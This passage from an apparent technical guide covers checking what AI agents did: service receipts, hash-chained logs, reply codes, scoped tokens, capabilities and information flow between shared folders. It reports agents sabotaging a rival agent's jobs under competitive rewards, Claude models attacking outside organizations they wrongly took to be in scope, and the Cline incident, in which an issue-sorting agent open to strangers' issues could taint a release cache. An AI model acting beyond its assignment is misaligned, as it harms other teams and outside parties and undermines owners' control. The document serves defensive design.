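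### Receipts from the service that acts

A receipt from the service that receives the call is closer to the effect. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol of this kind called Sello:

1. The agent calls a service with an authorization token, which contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
2. The service checks the token and performs or refuses the action.
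3. It writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, a status ("success", "error" or "denied") and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, verifies their signatures and decrypts them.

The agent can't forge these receipts because it never holds the service's key, but a service can sign "success" for something it didn't do. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera didn't measure how often Sello would catch a false report.

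An action may have been carried out even if its receipt is missing. A service could perform the action and crash before writing the receipt. The log's operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. The biggest practical problem is that services have to choose to take part, and none had as of Figuera's May 2026 draft.

Most of the rival systems Figuera surveys keep the signing key with the agent, its platform or a gateway its operator controls. One exception is Signet, in which the tool server signs responses with its own key, although Figuera's comparison table doesn't show this.

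Major AI companies sign some of what their models produce, but for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so its interface can confirm that Claude wrote them. If Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had sent an email, the signature would confirm that Claude wrote this, but not whether the email was sent.

### Hash-chained logs

A single signed receipt doesn't show whether someone has removed others from the record. A hash-chained log makes such changes easier to detect by linking each entry to the one before. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, the hash of entry n is

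hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ),

where eₙ is the content of the entry and SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of its input changes.

Suppose entry 7 records a request to send an order, entry 8 records the reply "250 OK", and entry 9 records that the agent told its user the order was sent. If someone later changes entry 8 to "550 refused", its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 9. Deleting entry 8 leaves a gap in the numbering, and the hash stored in entry 9 no longer matches the entry before it.

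Someone with full control of the log could change entry 8 and recalculate every later hash. To detect this, the owner needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change, stored somewhere that person can't alter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator runs its own tamper-evident log, others still have to trust the operator.

A hash chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment that planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28 because it had a separate record of events to compare with the harness's.

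A silent drop requires no tampering. The service did reply "250 OK", so entry 8 is accurate and the chain verifies, but the order is still missing.

### What a signature adds

The receipts differ as follows:

| Receipt | Who issues it | What it states | What a false one would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email delivery notice | A mail server on the route | The message reached a mailbox, or the next server accepted it | A forged email, or a server that reports wrongly |
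| Read receipt | The recipient's mail program | The program displayed, deleted or processed the message | A forged email, or a program that reports wrongly |
| Evidence from a qualified delivery service | A supervised provider | An identified addressee received the data at a given time | An error or dishonesty by the provider, a stolen key, or a successful impostor |
| Runtime receipt for a tool call | The software running the agent | The tool returned this output | A faulty runtime or a stolen key |
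| Service receipt for a tool call | The service that received the call | The service reports this result | An error or dishonesty by the service, or a stolen key |

A valid signature shows that someone with the signing key made a statement. Whether the statement is true depends on what the signer could observe and how accurately it reports. In the earlier example, the platform returned "ok" for 90% of the emails it dropped. If it had signed each "ok", an email marked "ok" would still have about a 4.5% chance of having been dropped. The signature would rule out forgery by others but not false reports by the platform itself.

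Signatures are still useful in a dispute. An agent's owner can show a signed "delivered" receipt to a court or another customer, and the platform can't easily deny having issued it. That may give platforms a reason to report more carefully. NabaOS receipts are weaker here because the same secret key creates and checks the authentication code. An outsider can't tell whether the runtime issued a receipt at the time or the runtime's operator forged it later.

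A signed statement is also more reliable when the signer controls the system where the action takes effect. A bank that signs "we credited this account" is reporting a change in its own ledger, while a mail service that signs "delivered to the supplier" may be relying on another company's server.

### Exchanging a message for a receipt

Ideally, a sender would get a receipt if and only if the recipient got the message. Suppose a buyer is sending a contract to a supplier. If the supplier signs a receipt first, the buyer can keep it and never send the contract, but if the buyer sends the contract first, the supplier can read it and refuse to sign. A protocol that prevents both outcomes is called a fair exchange protocol.

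Breaking the exchange into smaller steps doesn't solve the problem. Even and Yacobi showed this for contract signing in *Relations Among Public Key Signature Systems* (1980), and their argument also applies to receipts. Take any fixed protocol between two parties:

1. At the start, neither side has what it wants. At the end, both do.
2. Each message in the protocol adds only to what its receiver can work out.
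3. Some message must therefore be the first to give either side what it wants, and at that point only its receiver has it.
4. That side can stop there, leaving the other with nothing.

Pagnia and Gärtner extended the result in *On the Impossibility of Fair Exchange without a Trusted Third Party* (1999) by showing that a fair exchange would let the parties reach consensus. No deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if messages can take arbitrarily long and a party may crash. Unlike the two generals problem, fair exchange can fail even on a perfect network, because one side can choose to stop.

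A trusted third party can solve this by collecting the contract and the receipt and releasing both together. In "optimistic" protocols, which Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed in 1997, the third party steps in only if something goes wrong. Some protocols without a third party use randomness or release the items bit by bit, but these methods only reduce the chance or size of an unfair advantage.

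A qualified delivery service can act as the third party. It can hold the contract until the supplier has identified itself, then hand it over and issue the evidence of receipt, so the supplier cannot read the contract and then refuse to sign for it. The supplier can still decline to collect the contract. That outcome is fair, since neither side gets anything, but the contract remains undelivered.

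Fair exchange matters when the recipient would gain by denying receipt, as with a notice that ends a lease or starts a payment deadline. Most of an agent's messages don't need it. A supplier that wants an order, for example, has good reason to confirm it.

### Reply codes

An agent can get good evidence that a message was received, without any new system, by asking the recipient to reply with a code that appears only in the message. Someone guessing a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

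The agent has to check where the code appears, because a failure notice can contain the whole original message and automatic replies may quote it. A program that only searched incoming mail for the code could mistake a bounce for proof of delivery. It is safer to ask for a short answer in the recipient's own words that depends on the code, or to ask a question the recipient can answer only by reading the message, such as which of two delivery dates in the contract suits the supplier. Such a question also suits business emails better than a code.

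An agent writing to five people should give each a different code. Otherwise one recipient could forward the message to another, and the agent wouldn't know whose copy had arrived. A new code for each attempt also shows which attempt got through.

Clicking a unique web link is easier for the recipient than sending back a code, but it is weaker evidence because security software often opens links in incoming mail. Even a correct code doesn't show that the recipient agrees with the message or has authority to accept it. A missing reply doesn't show that the message was lost.

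Sometimes the recipient's ordinary behavior makes a code unnecessary, as when the supplier sends an invoice with the order number and the right quantities.

### Test addresses

An agent can also send a copy to a mailbox it controls at the recipient's provider. If the purchasing agent at buyer.example had copied its order to its own AgentMail inbox, that inbox would have stayed empty. The agent should then send the inbox an email from a domain known to work. If that email arrives, the inbox works and the problem is probably with the buyer's domain.

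A test copy can't reveal problems specific to one recipient, such as a mistyped address or a full mailbox. The earlier calculation assumed that a test copy would almost never arrive if the real email was dropped. That assumption is too optimistic if many emails are dropped because of such problems.

Suppose instead that half of the 5% drop rate comes from problems that would also stop the test copy, and that the test copy otherwise always arrives. If the test copy arrives, the chance that the real email was dropped is 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. The test roughly halves the risk, while a correct reply code from the supplier would almost eliminate it. But a test address needs no cooperation from the recipient, so an agent can use it before sending anything important.

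## Permission and assignment on shared systems

An agent can search a mailbox or look up a record only if the system lets it, so its permissions limit what it can verify as well as what it can change. On a system that several agents use, permissions also determine whose work an agent can undo. The system usually permits an agent to do more than its assignment, which is the work someone has given it.

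Suppose Maya, a developer, asks her agent to restart job 12, a failed step in the pipeline that prepares her team's software for release. A colleague's agent is using the same build system to prepare a different release, in a pipeline that includes job 21. If Maya's agent restarts job 21 by mistake, it could disrupt the colleague's release unless the build system's checks stop it.

### Access lists and roles

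Many systems keep an access control list for each resource, recording who may do what to it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, give a small example with three users and three files:

| User | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | no access |
| Bob | read | no access | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Each column of the table is one file's access list. Listing every user for every job would be tedious on a build system, so companies usually group permissions into roles, such as "project maintainer", and give a role to each account. Maya's request then goes as follows:

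1. The build system identifies the account making the request, here "release-agent".
2. It finds that this account is a project maintainer.
3. It checks that maintainers may restart jobs in this project.
4. It restarts the job.

None of these steps involves Maya or her instructions, so the system would also restart job 21. Its log would show an ordinary restart by an authorized account.

Miller and colleagues explain that access lists tend to be coarse because whoever maintains a list has to know the names on it, which is difficult if the names change constantly. Systems that use these lists therefore usually give permissions to accounts rather than to each running copy of a program. If a company runs 20 agents under one account, the build system can't tell them apart.

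### Delegated tokens

A token is data that a program presents to show what access it has. OAuth, a widely used family of standards, lets a user grant a program limited access through a token without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

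Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) divides the work among a client, which makes requests for the user, an MCP server, which provides the tools, and an authorization server, which issues tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorization server establishes who the caller is and what access they have, while the MCP server checks whether the token is valid there and whether the server's own policy allows the call.

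Each token carries scopes, which are labels for kinds of access. The MCP rules use "files:read" and "files:write" as examples. If the build system's MCP server had similar scopes for jobs, Maya's request could go like this:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server returns HTTP 401 and says that the client needs "jobs:read".
2. The client sends Maya to the authorization server, where she approves the access. The client receives a token.
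3. The agent looks up job 12 and asks to restart it. The server returns HTTP 403 with the error "insufficient_scope", because restarting needs "jobs:write".
4. Maya approves a new token with both scopes, and the client repeats the request.
5. The server checks that the token is valid, covers restarts, and came from the authorization server for use at this MCP server.
6. The MCP server asks the build system to restart the job.

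The MCP server needs a different token for the last step, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to pass on the one it received from the client. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes one way to get a new token, in which the server submits Maya's token to an authorization server and asks for one that works at the build system. The new token can allow less than the original and expire sooner, after a minute in the paper's example.

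The new token can identify the caller in two ways. With impersonation, it identifies only Maya to the build system. With delegation, it also shows that a program is acting for her, so anyone reading the log later can tell whether she restarted a job herself. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications don't represent such relationships consistently, and proposes that tokens separately identify the registered client, the person who gave the authorization, and the agent or other actor using that authorization.

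None of this necessarily protects job 21. If "jobs:write" covers every job that Maya may restart, and she may restart both, the mistaken request will pass the permission check. The build system would have a scope for a single pipeline only if its developers chose to create one.

Tokens can also accumulate permissions. Under the MCP rules, a client that requests an additional scope should include the scopes it has already requested, so that earlier work keeps functioning. An agent that reads files on Monday and restarts jobs on Tuesday may therefore still be able to do both on Wednesday, when it has a different assignment.

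Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and communicates through standard input and output should get its credentials from its environment rather than through MCP's authorization process. If Maya has stored an administrator's key in that environment, her agent may be able to use it.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its permissions because someone else tells it to. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how this happened to a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

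Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

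Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own permission for the statistics and the customer's permission for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The customer could not overwrite the billing file directly, so he or she used the compiler to do it.

Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because SYSX held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to choose between its two sources of authority, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

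An MCP server that uses one powerful account for everyone could let users take actions they don't have permission to take. Suppose Tom has no access to Maya's pipeline but asks his agent to cancel job 12. If the server forwards the request under its own account without checking Tom's rights, the build system will allow it. If the server instead used a token obtained through Tom's authorization, the build system could detect that he lacks permission.

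Agents are especially prone to this problem because they receive instructions and other text from many sources in the same prompt. For example, Ash used access from its owner, Wendler, to reset its mail setup at Shapira's request. The software on Ash's machine could check whether Ash was able to reset the account, but not whether Shapira should have been allowed to order the reset.

### Capabilities

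Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that a program can't forge, and it both identifies a resource and gives access to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file couldn't supply a capability for it.

Ordinary Unix systems can do something similar with open files. In University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher program opens the debugging file itself and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never has to open a file by a name the user chose.

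Maya's build dashboard could give the agent a capability to restart job 12. The build system would check only that the capability was genuine and still active. The agent couldn't restart job 21, because it would have no capability that referred to that job.

Maya could also withdraw the agent's access with a pair of small programs that Miller and colleagues describe. One forwards the agent's requests to the job, and Maya keeps the other, which can turn the forwarding off. If the agent has passed its access on to a second agent, turning off the forwarding cuts off both agents.

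| Scheme | What the system checks | Does it stop a request for job 21? |
|---|---|---|
| Access list with roles | Whether the account's role may restart jobs in the project | No |
| Delegated token | Whether the token is valid here and covers the request | Only if the token or Maya's own rights exclude job 21 |
| Capability for job 12 | Whether the agent holds a working capability for the job | Yes |

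Someone has to issue a capability for each job, but an agent investigating a failed release often can't know in advance which jobs it will need to restart. If Maya gives it a capability for the whole project to save time, job 21 is exposed again. Capabilities also don't stop a model from being wrong about what its user wants. An agent holding one capability from Maya and another from Tom could still use Tom's for Maya's task, though a program could log that choice and check it.

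A short-lived token limited to job 12 would offer much of the same protection on systems that already use OAuth. It is often harder to find out which job the agent should restart and to keep that information up to date.

### Kanchi's experiment on shared work

Agents may respect their assignments even when the system doesn't enforce them. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, tested this by giving pairs of agents permission to act on each other's work. Let P be the set of actions that the system permits and D the smaller set that the agent's instructions assign. A violation is a state-changing action in

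P \ D,

which means an action that is in P but not in D. For Maya's agent, cancelling job 21 would be a violation. Reading its status would not, because that changes nothing.

Kanchi argues that the gap between what a system permits and what someone has been assigned to do isn't a configuration error. Companies grant permissions by role and seldom change them, but they may reassign work every hour. People manage the difference through rules and reviews. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even if the system allowed it.

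Agents can fail to distinguish the systems they can reach from those they are meant to act on. Kanchi cites Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that Claude models had compromised three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that real systems were out of reach, and they acted on the false belief that "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

In Kanchi's main setting, two agents running the same model each owned one release pipeline. They competed for a limited pool of machines and had to finish by the twelfth round. Each agent had a written record of who owned what, but either could cancel or restart the other's jobs. In a second setting, each agent had a security incident to resolve, and the agents shared one slot for escalating incidents. In both, ordinary code detected violations by comparing a hash-chained log with the ownership record, so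 no model had to judge the agents' intentions.

The main experiment varied three things:

- **Reward:** an agent's reward depended either on its own result or on how it compared with the other agent.
- **Listing:** the actions presented to the agent either included one on the other agent's pipeline or didn't. The tool for that action was available in both cases.
- **Payoff:** the prompt either stated the consequence of that action or didn't.

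This gives eight combinations. Kanchi ran each one 52 times with each of three models, using the same starting situations. If Sᵢ is the agent's score and Sⱼ is the other agent's, the reward is

Rᵢ = (1 − λ)Sᵢ + λ(50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2).

The agent's reward is its own score when λ = 0 and depends only on the difference between the two agents' scores when λ = 1. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent is heading for a score of 0 while the other agent is heading for 100. Its reward will be 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If it cancels one of the other agent's jobs and that agent also scores 0, its reward rises to 50, although its own release is no closer to finishing.

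The table gives the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent committed a violation.

| Reward | Other agent's action listed? | Payoff stated? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
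| Competitive | No | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the action wasn't listed, no model committed a violation in any condition. When it was listed and the reward was competitive, stating the payoff raised the number of violations for every model, and Sonnet 4.5 committed a violation in all 52 runs. Competition without a stated payoff had a clear effect only on Sonnet 4.5. For the other two models, the difference could have been due to chance.

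The zeros are strong evidence that listing the action mattered, but they don't prove that agents never commit violations when it is unlisted. Even 52 independent runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. In two of the unlisted conditions, GLM-5 also returned no text in about a third of its calls. In an earlier test in the security setting, it committed a violation in one of ten runs where the action was absent, although the paper's text says that no model did.

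It is also unclear why listing had such a large effect. An agent that sees "cancel the other pipeline's job" among its options might take the listing as permission, despite the ownership record. But in the release setting, agents cited the reward or their relative standing in their reasoning for 347 of 396 violations (88%), so many of them seem to have acted to gain an advantage. A developer can reduce the temptation by listing only the agent's own jobs, although an agent that knows the tool exists may still find the others.

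### Newer models and enforcement

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 committed no violations in 100 runs. This is encouraging, but in 20 of those runs the action was absent, a condition in which older models almost never committed violations either. In the security setting with the action listed and its effect stated, each newer model had 0 violations in 10 runs, compared with 9 in 10 for Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. With only 10 runs, the true rate for a newer model could be as high as about 26%. Kanchi notes that Opus 5.5 may have recognized that it was in a test.

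The newer models usually explained their refusals by saying the action would be harmful or unfair. They mentioned ownership or scope in only about 28% of cases. An agent that refuses to sabotage a colleague's job might therefore still restart the job if it thinks this would help, without asking first.

GPT-6 Astra also committed no violations in the security test, but it returned no text on more than 90% of its calls, so its result is weak evidence of restraint.

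Kanchi then tested two ways of enforcing assignments in a revised version of the security setting. In one, a program compared each request with the ownership record and refused anything outside it. In the other, a smaller model decided which requests to refuse. Without enforcement, Sonnet 4.5 agents committed violations in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek agents in 24. The other agent missed an avoidable deadline in 15 and 14 runs, respectively. Both methods blocked every violation and reduced missed deadlines to at most one in 40 runs, but enforcing scope did not prevent all harm.

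The program was guaranteed to block every violation, because it refused exactly the actions that the experiment counted as violations. It also required no additional model calls. This result weakens Kanchi's claim that organizations can't limit access task by task. If a company has an accurate, machine-readable record of assignments, software can check each request against it without changing anyone's role. But the experiment's record was simple and ownership never changed, whereas a real company would have to update its record whenever people swapped work.

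Someone also needs the authority to maintain the record. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems where one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share under agreed rules. In a shared system, no organization can impose its assignments on all the agents. A buyer can tell its own agent not to cancel the supplier's jobs, but it needs the supplier's agreement, or the platform's help, to restrict the supplier's agent.

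Overlapping permissions also make verification harder. Maya's agent may restart job 12, confirm that it is running and report this accurately, but the colleague's agent may cancel it a minute later. If both agents use the "release-agent" account, the log will show that account restarting and then cancelling the job, and Maya could easily conclude that her own agent had cancelled it. Giving each agent its own identity would prevent that mistake, even if their permissions stayed the same.

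### The right to read back

In the access table by Miller and colleagues, Alice can write to the file "/u/markm/foo" but can't read it. An agent with her permissions could change the file and receive an acknowledgment, but it couldn't check the contents, however careful it was.

Limiting access can create this situation by accident. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access it needs. A developer who applies it to Maya's request might grant only permission to restart job 12. On some systems, permission to write includes permission to read, but Jones and colleagues note that each service defines its own scopes. The developer therefore has to check what "jobs:write" covers.

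It would be better for permission to do a task to include permission to check the result. An agent that has to confirm job 12 is running needs to read that job's status. It probably doesn't need the job's full log, which might contain passwords, or the status of every other job. This small additional permission lets the agent detect when its request has been silently dropped.

Withholding read access is sometimes justified. A company might let employees' agents add confidential complaints to a file that only an investigator can read. The system could still let an agent check whether an entry with a particular identifier exists, or a separate verifier with read access could answer "true", "false" or "unknown" without revealing the text.

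That verifier could itself become a confused deputy. If it answered any agent's questions about any complaint, someone could use it to find out whether a complaint named a particular manager. It should therefore report only whether the requesting agent's own entries exist and match what that agent sent.

Partial read access can be more misleading than none, because the agent may not know that anything is missing. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that if an app has access to only some of an organization's repositories, a request for all of them returns only the ones it can access. Most requests for lists also return only the first 30 results unless the app asks for more pages.

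Suppose an organization has ten repositories and an agent can read eight. A user asks the agent to remove an exposed password from all ten. The agent lists the repositories, removes the password from the eight it finds, searches them again, and reports that the password is gone. Each step worked, but the other two repositories may still contain the password. The agent should report which repositories it searched, and the user should compare that list with one from an administrator.

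### Refusals disguised as "not found"

A failed read-back can also mislead an agent about why it failed. The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, gives separate codes to three common problems:

| Code | What it normally means |
|---|---|
| 401 Unauthorized | The request lacks valid credentials |
| 403 Forbidden | The server understood the request but refuses it |
| 404 Not Found | The server didn't find the resource, or won't disclose that it exists |

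The standard allows a server to return 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource. GitHub does this for private repositories. In its documentation, GitHub advises developers who get a 404 for a resource they know exists to check whether their token has expired or lacks the necessary permissions. A 404 from GitHub can also mean that the web address has an extra slash or that the request used an unsupported method.

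Here, unlike in a silent drop, the agent knows that its request failed, but it may draw the wrong conclusion about the resource. If Maya's token has expired, her agent might tell her that the pipeline no longer exists, or create a new one to replace it.

A developer also ran into this, according to a *Feature Request* on GitHub's community forum. The developer tried to start an automated job with a badly formed token, and GitHub returned "404 Not Found". This was confusing because the address was correct, so the developer suggested returning "401 Unauthorized" instead.

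A refusal disguised as "not found" is especially risky after a deletion, because a successful deletion produces the same result. Suppose an agent asks a server to delete a file, the server fails to do it, and the agent's token then expires. If the agent tries to read the file and the server refuses with a 404, the response appears to confirm the deletion, although the file is still there.

A 404 is more likely to be misleading when access problems are common. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 checks on private pipelines that should exist. In 5 cases the pipeline no longer exists, and in 20 the agent lacks access. If the server returns 404 in all 25 cases, an agent that takes "not found" literally will be wrong in 20 of them, or 80%.

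However, the secrecy protects the names of private repositories, which might reveal an unannounced product or a confidential customer. If GitHub returned 403 for private repositories and 404 for names that didn't exist, an outsider could try thousands of names and learn which were in use. For a company planning an acquisition, preventing that could easily be worth some confusion among developers.

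But a server can hide whether a resource exists without suggesting that it is missing, as long as it gives outsiders the same response in both cases. That response could be a 404 with the message "not found, or you don't have access", which fits the HTTP definition and gives an agent a much better basis for its report. A harness could also add this explanation whenever a service uses 404 for both missing resources and denied access.

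A server can refuse some requests openly without revealing whether a hidden resource exists. It can reject an invalid token with a 401 before it looks for the resource, and the MCP rules require a 401 for invalid or expired tokens. If an agent can already read a pipeline but may not restart it, a 403 reveals nothing new about whether the pipeline exists. The server can then name the missing permission in the error, as in MCP's "insufficient_scope" response. GitHub provides a header listing the permissions that a request needs.

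When a service does disguise refusals, an agent can test its access before trusting a 404. For a deletion, it could do the following:

1. Read the file, along with another file in the same repository that should remain.
2. Delete the first file.
3. Read both again with the same token.
4. If only the first returns 404, report that it is no longer visible and was probably deleted. If both return 404, report that the result is unknown.

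This works when permissions apply to the whole repository. If each file has its own permissions, an agent that can read one file may have lost access to another, so someone with broader access would have to check.

An agent also shouldn't treat every 403 as a lack of permission. GitHub uses the same code when a program has made too many requests, in which case the agent should wait. If it asks Maya for broader access instead, she may grant permissions it doesn't need, and the request will still fail until the limit resets.

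## Permission leakage through shared writable resources

Permission leakage occurs when a shared writable resource gives an agent access or influence that its own permissions don't grant. Agents often cooperate through such resources, which include folders, memory stores, caches and documents. An access check usually covers one agent and one resource, so it can correctly stop Maya's agent from cancelling job 21 without detecting that her agent can write to a file from which a more powerful agent takes instructions.

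An agent with broad access can leak secrets by writing them where others can read them. It can also let others influence what it does, by reading and acting on something they can write. This second kind of leakage matters more for verification, because an agent that checks a shared record is relying on everyone who could have changed it.

Shared records also last longer than messages. *SoK* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, notes that stored state can preserve an interaction's influence and reintroduce it after the interaction has ended. A misleading note can therefore affect an agent that starts work a month later.

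### Three agents and two folders

Suppose a shop runs three agents. The intake agent reads customers' emails, the accounts agent can see bank records and pay refunds, and the website agent updates the public site. They share two folders:

| Agent | Requests folder | Summaries folder | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | write | none | Customers' emails |
| Accounts | read | write | Bank records and refunds |
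| Website | none | read | The public website |

Each permission looks reasonable by itself. To find out what the agents can reach together, the shop can do the following:

1. Draw an arrow from each agent to every folder it can write to.
2. Draw an arrow from each folder to every agent that can read it.
3. Start at each agent and follow the arrows until they lead nowhere new.

This gives one chain: intake → Requests → accounts → Summaries → website.

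More formally, let D be the set of pairs (x, y) where agent x can write to a folder that agent y can read. Here

D = {(intake, accounts), (accounts, website)}.

The effective access, written D⁺, also includes every pair connected by a chain of such steps:

D⁺ = D ∪ {(intake, website)}.

If a pair (x, y) is in D⁺, information from x can reach y and x can influence y. Bank details could therefore end up on the public website, and a customer's email could affect who gets a refund. The intake agent can also influence the website, although it shares no folder with the website agent.

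Now suppose the shop lets the intake agent read the Summaries folder so it can tell customers whether their refunds have been paid. This adds an arrow from Summaries to intake, and bank details can now reach anyone who emails the shop.

These arrows show what could happen. The accounts agent may well leave bank details out of its summaries, but the permissions don't prevent it from including them.

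*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979) distinguishes two ways a user can receive information they initially had no right to read. In a de jure transfer, the user gains the authority to read it. In a de facto transfer, the user gets the information itself, usually as a copy made with other users' help. The website agent could receive bank details de facto even though the bank's system would refuse all its requests. An auditor who checked only the permissions on the bank records would find nothing wrong.

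### The Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules

Two models from the 1970s give rules for preventing these flows. The Bell–LaPadula model protects secrecy. It gives each agent a and folder f a secrecy level L, and allows

- reading only if L(a) ≥ L(f), or "no read up";
- writing only if L(a) ≤ L(f), or "no write down".

The Biba model protects integrity, which here means keeping less trusted data from affecting more trusted work. It uses integrity levels I and reverses both rules:

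- reading only if I(a) ≤ I(f), or "no read down";
- writing only if I(a) ≥ I(f), or "no write up".

Suppose the accounts agent's level is "secret" and the website agent's is "public". Under Bell–LaPadula, the website agent can't read the Summaries folder if the folder is secret, and the accounts agent can't write to it if it is public, so the chain is broken either way. Biba breaks the chain at the Requests folder if the shop trusts the accounts agent more than the intake agent, which handles text from strangers.

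If the shop used the same levels for both models, the rules would together require L(a) = L(f) for any access, so each agent could use only folders at its own level. Refund requests would then never reach the accounts agent. A working system needs exceptions, such as a small program that the shop must trust to pass on only an order number and an amount after checking both against the sales records.

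Both models can also stop an agent from reading back what it wrote. Under Bell–LaPadula, a public agent may write to a secret log but not read it, as with the confidential complaints file. Under Biba, a trusted agent may write to an untrusted folder but not read from it. Biba's restriction makes some sense for verification, because a less trusted agent could have altered what the trusted agent would read.

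*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes using security labels of this kind for agents' memory. In its example, an agent learns one scientist's preferred crystallography methods and saves them in a research group's shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent may answer from the playbook and reveal unpublished research. In the proposed design, an ordinary program outside the model compares the labels before it allows a transfer. This can enforce the policy reliably, but only if someone has labeled the scientist's methods as private.

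### Whether a right can leak

The arrow method assumes that permissions stay the same, but some agents can change them by creating and sharing folders or starting other agents. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) examines whether an algorithm can determine in advance if a right could spread when permissions change.

They model a system as a table of rights, like the one for Alice, Bob and Carol, and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. For example, one command lets a file's owner give a friend permission to read the file.

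A command leaks a right r if it adds r to a table cell that didn't already contain it. The starting table is safe for r if no sequence of commands can leak r. Even deliberate sharing is a leak by this definition, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted users from the table before asking whether the remaining users could spread the right.

They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. The proof shows that a permission system can imitate any computer:

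1. Take any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
2. Represent each cell of the tape by a user, and the symbol in the cell by a right that this user has over itself.
3. Write commands that change these rights in the same way that the machine changes its tape. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another user.
4. Set up the commands so that one special right appears if and only if the machine reaches its final state.
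5. An algorithm that could always tell whether this right will leak could also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do that.

The result doesn't mean that every system leaks or that nobody can prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues conclude that designers have to consider individual systems or restricted classes of them. The answer depends on the restriction:

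| Type of system | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| Any commands, including ones that create users and files | Not in general |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes |
| No command creates anything | Yes, but it probably takes exponential time in the worst case |
| A specific system designed by Jones, Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

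The one-change restriction is unrealistic because a command couldn't both create a file and make someone its owner. The last row, from *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, shows that a well-chosen design can make the question easy to answer. Any real computer has limited storage, which makes the question decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues point out that this doesn't make it easy.

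If an operator doesn't let agents create shared folders or grant access to others, the arrows give every possible flow through the folders the operator has listed, and a program can follow them quickly even for thousands of agents. The operator may have no practical way to find out where a right could end up if agents can share whatever they own with agents they create.

A system that is safe in this sense can still reveal secrets. If the accounts agent copies bank details into the Summaries folder, the website agent can read them, but no new right appears in the table because the website agent could already read that folder.

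### The Cline incident

In February 2026, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. The credentials used to publish it had probably leaked through a cache that an issue-sorting agent shared with the release process.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company added a workflow to its GitHub repository on 21 December 2025 to have Claude analyze incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands while analyzing it. The workflow could read the source code and write to issues, but it had no permission to change the code and no credentials for publishing a release.

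Those publishing credentials belonged to the nightly release process. But both workflows could use the same build cache, which stores files from earlier runs to save time. The release process loaded files from the cache, so someone who took control of the issue-sorting agent could use the cache to influence the release process. The chain had the same form as the one in the shop: stranger → issue-sorting agent → cache → release process.

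Kanchi writes that the issue-sorting agent shared "coarse CI/CD credentials" with the release pipeline, whereas Cline reports that they shared a cache. The difference affects the remedy, because the agent had no publishing rights to take away.

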